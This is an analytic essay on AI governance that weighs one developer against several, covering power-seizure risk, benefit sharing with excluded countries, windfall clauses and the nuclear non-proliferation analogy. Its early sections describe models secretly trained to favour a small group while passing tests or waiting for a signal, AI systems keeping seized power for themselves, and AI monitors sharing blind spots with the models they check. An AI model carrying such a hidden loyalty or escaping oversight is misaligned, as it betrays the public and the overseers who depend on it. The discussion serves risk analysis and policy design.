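Another route is secret loyalty, in which somebody inside a developer trains a model to favour a small group while behaving normally in tests. Ministries and armed forces then adopt the model because it is the best available. It might spend years giving advice that slightly favours the group, or wait for a signal before it acts. Insiders could also keep the most capable model for themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade before anybody else has a comparable one.

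A monopoly makes all three routes easier. A president can more easily control one project than several, fewer outsiders have the expertise to find a secret loyalty, and no competitor forces the insiders to release their best model. Hadshar and Davidson note that competition has one opposite effect, since a chief executive in a fierce race can more easily justify skipping the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty.

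A coup could also end in an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use other people to supervise them. If those systems had goals of their own, they could keep the power for themselves. Some precautions work against both dangers. An audit for hidden goals might find a loyalty that someone planted or a goal that arose by accident, and protecting the weights from tampering makes it harder for a person or an AI system to plant a loyalty.

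### One flaw in every copy

If every hospital, ministry and army uses versions of the same model, they all share its undetected flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor raised the concern that attackers could exploit such a shared weakness. A very capable model could cause harm even without an attacker, because the flaw might be in its goals.

A monopoly also makes such a flaw harder to find. Developers increasingly need AI systems to check the work of other AI systems, because people cannot read everything the systems produce. If the checker and the system it checks are versions of the same model, they may share a blind spot or a hidden loyalty. A rival's model provides a more independent check, though less so if the rival copied the first model's training methods or trained on its output.

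In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one reader wants as few projects as possible, because a single dangerous system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A co-author, apparently Davidson, replies that one good developer could save the rest. That developer might find a safety method that others can use, show by experiment that ordinary training produces power-seeking systems, or prove that careful development can be profitable.

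The commenter gives these three achievements, if they happen, a 75%, 30% and 20% chance of meaningfully changing the risk, but doubts that companies would share valuable secrets with competitors.

Suppose each developer has a 40% chance of learning how to make its systems safe, independently of the others. A monopoly has a 40% chance of success. With five developers, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, but only a 1% chance that all five do. Having five developers is therefore far safer than having one if one developer's success can protect everybody, but far more dangerous if one developer's failure can destroy everybody.

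The author expects the benefit of having a good developer to far outweigh the risks at present and for the next few years. That balance might reverse once superhuman AI can design weapons that could end the world. This would favour having several developers now and fewer later, but governments may find it much harder to close powerful companies than to keep new ones from starting.

### Who holds the monopoly

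The danger also depends on who controls the single project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a case in which AI speeds up AI research so much that the first project to build AGI soon has superintelligence and nobody can catch up. Such a project might automate nearly the whole economy, rapidly build an army and stop anyone else from building a rival. Unless other powers intervened quickly, the people with authority over its models would in effect govern the world.

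How likely this is depends on how fast AI progresses, how long fast progress lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. Nobody knows any of these, and Forethought holds its recommendations weakly.

A private company is the easiest monopolist to stop, because its government can monitor it and take it over by force. But if the government acts too late, a company is a poor institution to hold political power. Its rules exist to protect shareholders, and a chief executive with a superintelligent AI could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. A leading company could also gain a monopoly without anybody choosing one, if it automated its own research before its rivals did.

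No higher authority can take over a state's project. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, but these are dangerous threats to rely on. A national monopoly could also begin with very few people in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the US Defense Production Act might let a president take so much of the compute supply that private frontier training would become impossible. Whether a president could use the act this way without Congress or the courts is contested.

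If an alliance develops frontier AI together and one member government becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it from inside the project. This lowers the risk that one leader takes over. But an alliance would be harder for outsiders to restrain than a single state, because it would have more military power and could control the whole chip supply chain. It may therefore raise the risk that the members dominate everyone else.

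A body with wide membership would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, which could reduce racing. Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies, because a UN-led project would be less feasible, give more power to authoritarian governments and risk deadlock in the Security Council. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition.

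The survey is weak evidence about how people would want to govern a shared AI project. Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people widens representation more than a hundred-million-fold, while then including all 8 billion people widens it only about another tenfold. This may be a fair measure of the variety of views in a government, but it is a poor measure of safety from domination, since the billions of people left out would still depend on the members' restraint.

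### What safeguards cost

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge power, and they say they have not seen a plan that seems nearly robust enough. Physical controls, such as the shutdown switches and divided weights in Forethought's international project, are probably harder to ignore than rules.

Dividing control makes the project slower and gives thieves more organisations to attack, as Forethought acknowledges. It also makes needless shutdowns more likely. If each of the nine founding governments could shut down the data centres on its own, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or to win a dispute, there would be a 17% chance of a needless shutdown every year. Requiring three governments to act together would prevent most of these shutdowns, but it would also give a leader who was seizing the project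 more time to finish. Even if the weights are divided, the project has to decrypt a model to run it, and the country that hosts the data centre might keep the running copy.

Voting rules cause less delay if they cover only a few decisions, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives this as a reason for leaving daily matters to the United States. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI and what principles it trains the AI to follow, would need wider agreement, so members could forbid loyalty to any one country or person. Limiting votes this way saves time but reduces safety, because every other decision remains under American control. For example, a rule about releasing models would not prevent a coup if insiders could use an unreleased model freely.

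Forethought would fix each country's votes in advance instead of tying them to population, since a country with advanced AI might otherwise gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens. The members would renegotiate the whole arrangement within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Renegotiating avoids locking in a bad design, but a government that had gained a great deal of power by then might refuse to give it up.

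Audits and pauses try to catch problems before anyone has to vote or pull a switch. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise development, but describes how the country could make a national project safer. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. A team separate from the people managing the risk would estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint. Staff could raise objections through a protected channel, where each objection would have to be resolved and someone else would speak for the staff to keep them anonymous.

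Her precedent is the system for urgent warnings from American intelligence agencies, set up in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI project could use a similar system when a model unexpectedly showed a dangerous ability.

Frequent checks take time, though. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Effective compute also counts gains from better algorithms. If it grew a hundredfold, the three rules would require six, three and two rounds of tests. If each round stopped work for a month, the strictest rule would delay work by four months more than the loosest. A monopoly with no foreign rival could easily accept that delay,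 but a national project racing China might decide it could not.

Most of these checks would also be run by one government. An internal auditor may catch a careless engineer but would struggle to restrain the president who controls the project. Auditors from other countries would be more independent, but each could leak secrets.

### Several projects under one rule

Governments could instead keep several developers and impose binding rules on all of them. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that developers should need a central body's approval before they train a significantly more capable model. The commenter who wants fewer projects replies that regulation this strict already amounts to centralisation. But the central body would have a veto and no model of its own, so it could stop a project without gaining the means to seize power. However, the body might be slow, or the companies it regulates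 might come to influence it.

To stop one company from pulling too far ahead, Hadshar and Davidson would require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Selling the weights would spread dangerous models more widely. It could also make the race closer, which *Racing to the Precipice* suggests would make everyone less careful. This rule would make the central body's veto more important.

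A compromise would allow one project to do the initial training and safety tests, then require it to share its models with many companies that adapt and sell them. Customers would have a choice of suppliers, and the project would have less money and influence. But every product would come from the same base model, so a flaw or secret loyalty in that model might be present in all of them.

### One developer, a few or many

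A rough calculation can combine the two risks. Suppose each developer has an independent 1% chance of losing control of its AI, and a monopolist has a 9% chance of seizing power. Suppose the second risk is halved with two developers, cut to a third with three, and so on, because rivals can expose and resist each other. Each of the last two columns changes one of these invented figures.

| Developers | Loss-of-control risk | Power-seizure risk | Total risk | Total if a monopolist's seizure risk is 1% | Total if each developer's loss-of-control risk is 0.1% |
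|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 6.4% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.8% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.9% | 10.4% | 9.7% | 1.9% |

With the main figures, the risk of catastrophe is lowest with three developers. It is lowest with one if a monopolist is as unlikely to seize power as to lose control of its AI. Ten is the safest number in the table if developers rarely lose control.

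Racing lowers the number of developers at which total risk is smallest. If every additional rival adds one percentage point to each developer's risk of losing control, the main total is 9.9% with one developer, 8.3% with two and 11.5% with three. In the discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one author, apparently Davidson, reached a similar ordering. Conversations had made him more worried about races, but he still thought two projects were probably better than one, and probably also better than six.

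The calculation treats both catastrophes as equally bad. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than a permanent dictatorship would give more weight to loss of control and prefer fewer developers. The calculation also assumes that the developers are close enough in capability to restrain each other, but nine weak companies would do little to stop a tenth that was years ahead.

The developers' locations also matter. Three American companies could expose each other's secret loyalties, but a president who controlled all three would face little more resistance than one who controlled a single project. A developer in Seoul or Paris would be a better check on that president than a fourth one in California. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that governments find it harder to regulate a race across borders, so the foreign developers that best protect against a seizure of power may also be the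 hardest to bring under common rules.

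## Whether shared benefits can meet the claims of excluded countries

A common rule, a monopoly or a lack of money could keep most countries from building frontier AI. People who accept that outcome usually propose giving those countries a share of the benefits in return. Whether that is fair depends on what the countries lose, and money can make up for some losses better than others. A government could use a dividend to pay nurses, but a foreign supplier could still switch off the software the nurses depend on.

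### What each form of sharing can replace

Excluded countries have at least five possible claims: to income from AI, to the use of advanced systems, to self-determination, to security against coercion, and to a voice in decisions. Dennis and colleagues suggest that "sharing governance" could be a fourth form of benefit sharing, alongside sharing development resources, access to systems and financial proceeds. The table matches the five claims with these four forms. Its entries are judgements, not results from their study.

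| Claim | Development resources | Access to systems | Financial proceeds | Votes or vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Slowly, if local firms succeed | Partly, through higher productivity | Yes | No |
| Use of advanced systems | Partly, by running open models | Yes, while the service lasts | If a supplier is willing to sell | Only if they cover access |
| Self-determination | Partly | Very little, or somewhat more with open weights | Very little | Partly |
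| Security against coercion | Partly, if the country holds the chips itself | No, and it may add dependence | Partly, if the country controls the asset | Yes, if they include a veto on cut-offs that the builder must obey |
| Voice in decisions | No | No | No | Yes |

Money is the simplest answer to the first claim because a country can spend it on whatever it needs most. Malawi, for example, may want fertiliser more than chatbots. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept redistributed profits as one way to meet everyone's claim to benefit from advanced technology, as long as people receive something they can use. They also allow inventors to keep more than others, so the claim doesn't require equal shares.

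Some countries may need the money to replace income they lose to AI. Dennis and colleagues warn that AI could erode the advantage many poorer countries have in labour-intensive work. A country whose call centres closed because of AI would have a claim to income even if it had never wanted a frontier developer of its own.

Money can also pay for access, but only where suppliers offer it and people can get online. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, which according to Dennis and colleagues was 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of performance have been falling, so cost may become a smaller obstacle. But lower prices don't help people who can't get online. About a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023.

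Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think technology sometimes helps poor people more than cash does, partly because donors attach conditions to aid. They point to mobile phones, which improved livelihoods, education and public health in low-income countries without requiring better institutions first. If AI works the same way, access to a good medical model might be worth more to a rural clinic than the money spent providing it.

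Self-determination is much harder to transfer. Dennis and colleagues define it as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its own people's values and needs, without undue outside control. Chips and training come closest, but a donor may insist on monitoring how the chips are used, and chips are of little use without engineers and data. A country can keep open weights permanently, but it still depends on others to build the next model. A transfer large enough to meet the claim in full would create a new frontier developer, which the exchange is supposed to avoid.

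Sharing can make coercion easier. A frontier state could share generously until other countries relied on its systems, then threaten to withdraw them. It could also restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then relax the restriction in return for concessions. A dividend creates a similar weakness if a government comes to rely on it for a tenth of its budget and the payer can stop it at any time.

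No amount of cash or computing time gives excluded countries a voice in decisions about AI. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of seven recent international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries took part in none.

Countries will rank the five claims differently. Malawi probably cares most about income and useful systems, which the rest of the world could provide fairly easily. France already has both, so it has more reason to care about self-determination and coercion. Benefit sharing therefore appeals most to countries that could not have built frontier AI anyway, and least to the few whose restraint would affect the risk.

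### Sharing that raises the risk

Dennis and colleagues describe five problems that could affect any form of benefit sharing:

- It may be redundant, because markets may spread the benefits anyway. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 by the time of the study.
- It may be intractable, because governments and companies would have to act against their own interests, and one resource is often useless without the others.
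- It may increase the risks from AI.
- Geopolitics may limit it, since leading states will be least willing to share when AI matters most to their power.
- Leading states may use it to coerce the recipients.

The third problem applies mainly to development resources and access. Wider access lets more people misuse AI, for example to develop biological weapons, and makes it harder to keep security standards uniform. Sharing resources can also bring new competitors to the frontier and so intensify the race. Dennis and colleagues think the harm could outweigh the benefits. Poorer countries might suffer most, since they have less money to prepare for an attack or recover from one.

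They reach this conclusion by argument rather than measurement. The argument about competition relies on race models like Stafford and colleagues', so it applies mainly to recipients with some chance of catching up. The argument about misuse applies to other recipients too, since a criminal needs only one person with access to a dangerous model.

Suppliers can reduce the risk of misuse by keeping control of what they share. A cloud company could check whether customers are using donated compute to train a high-risk model. With structured access, a developer can block dangerous requests and limit changes to the model. But these methods work because the supplier can refuse or withdraw service, and recipients worry about that power. The safest forms of access are therefore among the worst at protecting a country from coercion. Open weights protect it better, but they are the hardest to make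 safe.

Taking scarce compute from leading developers might also slow progress at the frontier and delay new medicines that would have helped the recipients too. People who want more time for safety research would count the slowdown as a benefit.

### When recipients spend the money on compute

Sharing financial proceeds avoids most of this danger at first, because money alone does not give anyone the knowledge to make a pathogen or bring a second-best developer level with the best. A country that receives a copy of the model weights can use them the same day, while one that receives money has to find chips, electricity and engineers and then train a model. Other governments would have months or years to notice.

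Dennis and colleagues point out that countries that receive financial proceeds can use them to buy AI resources. The risk depends on how much money these countries get and whether anyone will sell them enough chips.

Forethought's plan gives a sense of the amounts. If its project paid out $1 trillion a year and $100 billion of that went to countries that had stopped training frontier models, France would receive about $740 million a year and India about $10 billion. Abecassis and colleagues expect the hardware for the leading cluster to cost $20.6 billion in 2028. France would need 28 years of payments to buy that cluster, but India would need only about two. Together, the recipients could buy nearly five a year. (A project that earned this much would probably have a far more expensive cluster by then, so the recipients might still be well behind.)

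Telling recipients what to buy would do little to keep the money from funding chips. A government that gets $1 billion for clinics can spend it on clinics and move $1 billion of its own health budget to chips. Paying citizens directly would make this harder, although the government could still tax them. A more reliable safeguard is to let countries spend the money freely and control large sales of chips, as both Belfield and Hendrycks et al. propose for other reasons. Such controls would keep the proceeds from adding much to the risk of a new frontier developer, which a large enough dividend could otherwise fund.

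Most compute purchases would probably be harmless, so governments would need to watch for very large training runs rather than every recipient that spends money on AI.

Payments can also create a bad incentive. If they are offered only to countries that stop a promising AI programme, other countries have a reason to start one. A formula based on population or need avoids this, but it sends much of the money to countries that were never going to build frontier AI, so the builder may question what it gains by paying.

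### A pledge that makes the race safer

Sharing profits could make AI developers more careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams cut safety partly because they hate to lose. If the winner has to share some of the profits, losing is less bad, so teams have less reason to cut safety.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a pledge to that model. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed the windfall clause as a way to spread the gains from AI. Under it, companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits. The promise costs them little when they make it, because few expect to earn that much.

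The winner must donate a share τ of the prize. Enmity, e, measures how bad it is to lose to a rival, and w measures how much a firm minds the prize going to good causes instead of to itself. At w = 0 the firm is as happy to see the money donated as to keep it, and at w = 1 it finds the donation as bad as a disaster.

If AI turns out safe, winning is worth 1 − τw to a firm. The donated part has the same value to the firm whoever wins, so winning is better than losing only by e(1 − τ). Dividing this gap by the value of winning gives

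effective enmity = e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

Firms then behave as they would in the original race if its enmity were reduced to this level. The leader can be more careful because the runner-up is less desperate to overtake it.

The table applies the model to two firms that know each other's capabilities. Enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability, μ, is 2, the values Bova and colleagues use for a typical race. The payoffs are what each firm expects before it learns who is ahead, on a scale where a certain, safe win with no donation is worth 1.

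| Share of prize pledged | Disaster risk, w = 0.3 | Expected payoff, w = 0.3 | Disaster risk, w = 0.5 | Expected payoff, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.62 | 16% | 0.53 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 0.68 | 4.5% | 0.50 |
| All | 0% | 0.70 | 0% | 0.50 |

The pledge makes the race safer at both w = 0.3 and w = 0.5, but the firms gain from it only at w = 0.3. There, they like the causes enough that the extra safety is worth more to them than the money they expect to lose. At w = 0.5 they would rather race without the pledge. With two firms, the firms gain from a full pledge if w is below about 0.42.

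More competitors make the pledge more attractive. With five firms the limit rises to about 0.67, because the race without a clause is so dangerous that each firm expects to gain little from it. Firms might then sign even if they would rather let a rival win than see the money donated. Bova and colleagues still advise governments against making races more dangerous to encourage signing, since the negotiations might fail.

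A windfall clause could serve both equity and safety if the money went to excluded countries and three other conditions held. First, every competitor must sign, because the pledge in this model takes effect only when all have joined. A Chinese or French developer could block an American agreement by refusing. Second, firms must expect the winner to pay. Third, they must value the donations, and a company that wants to cure cancer may not care much about funding Malawi's budget. Letting firms choose the causes would lower w, but excluded countries could then receive less.

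The clause must also hold after firms learn who is ahead. Bova and colleagues argue that firms would rarely want to leave at that point, which seems right when the race is close. In the earlier example of a leader with a capability of 0.9 and a runner-up with 0.6, the leader runs a 40% risk of disaster without a clause. If w is 0.3, a pledge of 49% is enough to remove the risk, and the leader's payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.85.

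A leader with a comfortable advantage has less to gain from the clause, and it is also the firm most likely to owe the money. The condition Bova and colleagues derive implies that, if the firms had pledged the whole prize and w were 0.3, the leader would do better without the clause whenever its lead already allowed a safety level above 0.7. With the values in the table, this would happen in about 68% of races. The leader might accept a smaller pledge instead of none, but the others would have to agree to it.

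Bova and colleagues leave states and cross-border clauses to later research. A rival's promise to share profits may not make a government that wants military superiority any less desperate. The model therefore gives less reason to expect profit sharing to calm great powers than to expect it to calm companies.

### What earlier promises delivered

Rich countries' record on aid gives excluded countries good reason to doubt pledges to share AI's benefits. The UN has long asked developed countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries spent more than that in 2023. Voters seldom punish a government for missing the target, and recipients cannot take the government to court.

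Early sums for AI were also small. In 2024 the United States announced a partnership that pledged $100 million for training and wider access to AI in developing countries. Divided among the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, that would be about 14 cents each.

Other benefit-sharing agreements have disappointed too. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) notes that poorer countries have usually not received a fair return when researchers in richer countries use their genetic resources, for instance to make products to fight pandemics. The UN has called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, but most of the gains have gone to countries with space programmes. These cases show how easily a general promise can leave the stronger side to decide what it owes, though they do not show that a deal on AI must fail.

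Companies have also changed their promises. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, which could then give the money away. It dropped the cap in 2025 as it sought more investment. Anthropic has a legal duty to consider the public benefit, but Dennis and colleagues note that this does not require it to give away profits above any threshold. Companies will probably face the most pressure to abandon a windfall pledge when they start to expect a windfall.

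A supplier may also have a good reason to break a promise of access. In January 2025, the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria, and some excluded Libya, Myanmar or Venezuela too. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in 2026, a hospital in Nairobi could have asked for the model to protect its own computers and been too low on the priority list to get it.

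The Mythos decision may well have been right. But if an agreement lets the builder withhold any system it considers dangerous, other countries cannot easily tell caution from favouritism. The builder might call a model too risky for Kenya while selling it to a bank in London. An outside panel could judge such refusals, though its members would need sensitive information about what the model can do.

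### The nuclear bargain

The closest precedent is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five nuclear powers kept their weapons for the time being, and the other parties agreed not to acquire any. In return, Article IV recognised every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI committed all parties to negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm.

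The nuclear powers have kept their promise to share peaceful nuclear technology better than their promise to disarm. Many countries received reactors, training or medical equipment. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of the warheads they held in the 1980s, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have arsenals. Non-nuclear countries have found it hard to prove a breach because Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires negotiations in good faith but sets no date or number of warheads. Miotti's draft AI treaty uses the same good-faith language for sharing benefits, so it would leave latecomers with a similar complaint.

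Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built weapons, and North Korea built them after announcing its withdrawal. Dennis and colleagues write that the restrictions have produced a lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear countries that has become more contentious over time. These accounts are compatible, because an unequal agreement can make the world safer for decades while the weaker parties grow less willing to defend it.

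The treaty's peaceful assistance may also have undermined its main purpose. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful work. Political scientists disagree about how typical this was.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists seemed to raise the risk. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow looked at projects run by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes and inspects civil nuclear work. They found that countries that got help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the preparation and handling of reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue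 weapons.

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) is more reassuring. It found that countries that had nuclear power plants, or were building them, were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller accepts that a power programme gives a country skills useful for building weapons. But he argues that it also draws attention, which makes a secret weapons project more likely to be discovered, and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

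These studies measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A country can sign a cooperation agreement or learn to reprocess fuel without ever running a power station. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for peaceful help. Researchers can adjust for known threats and rivalries but cannot observe what a leader privately intends. The evidence gives some reason to be careful about help that brings a country close to a weapon, and less reason to fear nuclear cooperation in general.

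In AI, the nearest equivalents of help with the nuclear fuel cycle are compute for large training runs and knowledge of training methods. Supervised use of a finished model is more like buying electricity. By Miller's argument, such use might help sustain a ban on frontier training, because a country whose hospitals and firms relied on the service would have more to lose by breaking the ban. But latecomers want to escape that dependence.

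The comparison with nuclear technology is imperfect, partly because the peaceful uses of AI are harder to share separately. A power station cannot destroy a foreign city as a bomb can, but one general-purpose AI model might help both a doctor and an attacker. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can also copy them at almost no cost, which is not true of plutonium.

On the other hand, the supply chain for advanced chips is easier to control than the one for nuclear goods. Belfield reports that each sensitive good covered by the main nuclear export group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A few governments could therefore supply chips to member countries and deny them to everyone else, as Belfield proposes. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would deny countries outside it AI chips that could help them build superintelligence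 without supervision.

Such a penalty works only if the suppliers keep to it. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters made an exception that let them sell civil nuclear technology to India, although it had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons in return for this kind of trade could reasonably ask what they had gained. Suppliers in an AI agreement would be tempted to make similar exceptions whenever an important country stayed outside.

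Countries would probably also give up more by forgoing frontier AI than by forgoing nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons bring security and status but earn no money, while a frontier model may bring in revenue as well as military power. The gap between members could also keep growing. A country that stops training AI today cannot know what the builder will have in ten years, whereas a non-nuclear state in 1970 knew roughly what it was giving up.

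### Promises that are costly to break

In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) propose a single framework that combines redistribution, transfers of technology and skills, and non-proliferation. This is close to the nuclear bargain with money added. To do better than Articles IV and VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the builder of frontier AI would have to make specific commitments and put up something it would lose if it broke them.

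One way to share AI's benefits with excluded countries is through company shares. Dennis and colleagues describe a public fund, or perhaps one set up by a group of governments, that would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund's income would rise with the companies' profits, so it would pay most when AI was disrupting other countries' economies most. Unlike aid, the payments would not need a new vote in a rich country's parliament each year. The World Internet Conference paper suggests AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, with the Global Environment Facility as a model. Institutions like these could hold the shares.

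Owning shares does not guarantee payment, though. A company can reinvest its profits and pay no dividend, issue new shares that dilute the old ones, or move its best technology to another company. The state where the shares are registered can freeze them. Fixed rights to a share of revenue would prevent some of these problems, and holding the shares in several countries would make a freeze harder. Neither measure would restrain an AI builder that could ignore the courts.

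In an escrow arrangement, the builder deposits money with a third party, which pays it to the other countries if the builder breaks the agreement. Suppose the builder promises $100 billion a year for ten years and deposits another $100 billion as security. If it defaulted at the start, it would lose the deposit but save $1 trillion, so the deposit alone would not stop it. By the last year, the deposit would equal the $100 billion it still owed.

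At the start, however, the other countries are also protected by their ability to threaten to resume their own programmes. That threat weakens as they fall further behind, while the deposit covers a growing share of what the builder still owes. The danger is greatest in the middle. If the builder gained an unbeatable lead after three years, it would still owe $700 billion, and the deposit would cover a seventh of that. A larger deposit would help, but the builder may not be able to afford one before the profits arrive.

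The parties could also proceed in small steps. A country might pause its largest training runs without dismantling its data centres, and move to the next stage only after the builder had paid for the last one. This protects countries with frontier programmes they could restart, such as China and perhaps France, but not Malawi, which has no such programme. The paused programmes would remain a danger if the agreement collapsed.

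Voting rights could protect countries' payments and access without giving every country control over the laboratory. Company law often requires the holders of one class of shares to approve any change to their rights. An AI treaty could similarly require a majority of recipient countries to approve any change in the dividend formula or any decision to cut off a whole country, except in a short emergency. This would give outsiders more power than Forethought's voting plan does. A builder would accept this only if it wanted the other countries' cooperation badly enough.

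A vote matters little if the builder ignores it, so recipients may want a safeguard that doesn't depend on the builder's cooperation. Software customers sometimes arrange for a third party to keep a program's source code and release it if the supplier stops supporting them. A similar arrangement could release the weights of an older AI model if the builder cut off service without good reason. Hospitals could then keep running, though not with the latest system. Each stored copy would be another target for thieves, so the model would have to do little harm if it leaked, which is harder to ensure with a more useful model.

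Bargaining power may protect some countries better than any contract. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could demand better terms because it is a huge market, the second largest for OpenAI. They also see potential in regional alliances. If India and the countries that control parts of the chip supply chain insisted on the same rights for every country, Malawi would be safer than if each country negotiated alone. But a frontier state could prevent this by offering India a good private deal.

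Sharing benefits does not need to wait for a treaty. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure and with narrow AI tools for farming, health care and public services, which carry little risk of misuse. A government that paid for cables in Malawi every year would meet part of the claims to income and access. It would also give others some evidence that it keeps its promises, though only weak evidence of what it would do with a trillion dollars and no rival.

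## How much added risk a gain in equity could justify

Even generous benefit sharing would leave some claims unmet, above all the claim to self-determination. A latecomer could admit that its new frontier developer would raise the risk of catastrophe a little and still ask everyone else to accept the added risk. Societies accept some extra deaths for good reasons, such as building a fast road to a remote town. The difficulty is deciding how much extra risk is too much and who may impose it on whom.

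### Lives gained and lives risked

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Raising the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points therefore costs 8.2 million expected deaths. (A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cost a tenth as many.)

We can weigh this against the lives that faster development would save. In 2024, 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday, 58% of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026), a release from WHO and its partners. Nobody seems to have estimated how many of these deaths wider AI capability would prevent. If it prevented 10%, to take an illustrative figure, it would save 490,000 lives a year.

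Some of that gain would come from access to other people's systems, so it is no reason to add a frontier developer. Write f for the share that does require one, and ΔR for the added risk of extinction. The time needed for the gains to make up for the risk is

years = (ΔR × 8.2 billion) / (f × 490,000)

| Share of the gain that needs a new frontier developer (f) | Lives gained per year | Years to make up for 0.1 points of added risk | Largest one-off risk that 20 years of gains would offset |
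|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 490,000 | 17 | 0.12 points |
| 50% | 245,000 | 33 | 0.06 points |
| 10% | 49,000 | 167 | 0.012 points |
| 1% | 4,900 | about 1,700 | 0.0012 points |

For child deaths, f is probably close to the bottom of the table. WHO says that proven, cheap measures such as vaccines and skilled care at birth could prevent most of them, and UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), the report behind these figures, concludes that the tools to end such deaths already exist. The leading infectious diseases cause 54% of under-five deaths in sub-Saharan Africa but only 9% in Europe and Northern America, which reached that share without AI. A model that helps a Malawian clinic plan its vaccine deliveries doesn't have to be at the frontier or built by Malawi.

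The share, f, would be higher if access were unreliable. If there were a one-in-five chance that foreign suppliers would cut off a region's clinics, and a new developer would then serve them, f would be about 20%. Incumbents can therefore weaken the case for a new developer by making access harder to withdraw.

Other corrections matter much less than the hundredfold range in f. Counting adults would increase the gain, but child deaths are likely to fall anyway, which would reduce it. If we count years of life instead of lives, and a saved child gains 60 years while the average person has 40 left, the figure in the first row falls from 17 years to 11.

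The table also counts the added risk only once, whereas a new developer would probably impose some risk every year it operated. Even if the whole gain depended on that developer, the gain would offset the added risk only if that risk stayed below about 1 in 17,000 a year. If three developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing extinction, adding a fourth like them would raise the total risk by 0.97 percentage points. That is 80 million expected deaths, more than the number of children under five who die worldwide in 16 years.

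Nobody can estimate extinction risk to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, so the calculation can't be used to approve a particular newcomer. It can show that a newcomer about as dangerous as the incumbents in this example would add far more risk than the gain in equity could justify, and that help which adds almost no risk, such as vaccines or a supervised medical model, would be easy to justify.

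Including future generations makes the test stricter, but how much stricter is disputed. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that common estimates of the value of preventing extinction are far too high, partly because they ignore background risk, the chance that something else ends humanity later. For example, if other dangers carried a 10% risk of extinction each century, humanity could expect about ten more centuries, however well AI went. At ten billion lives a century, 0.1 percentage points of added risk would still reduce the expected number of future lives by 100 million, about 12 times the expected deaths among people alive now.

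### If AI could end ageing

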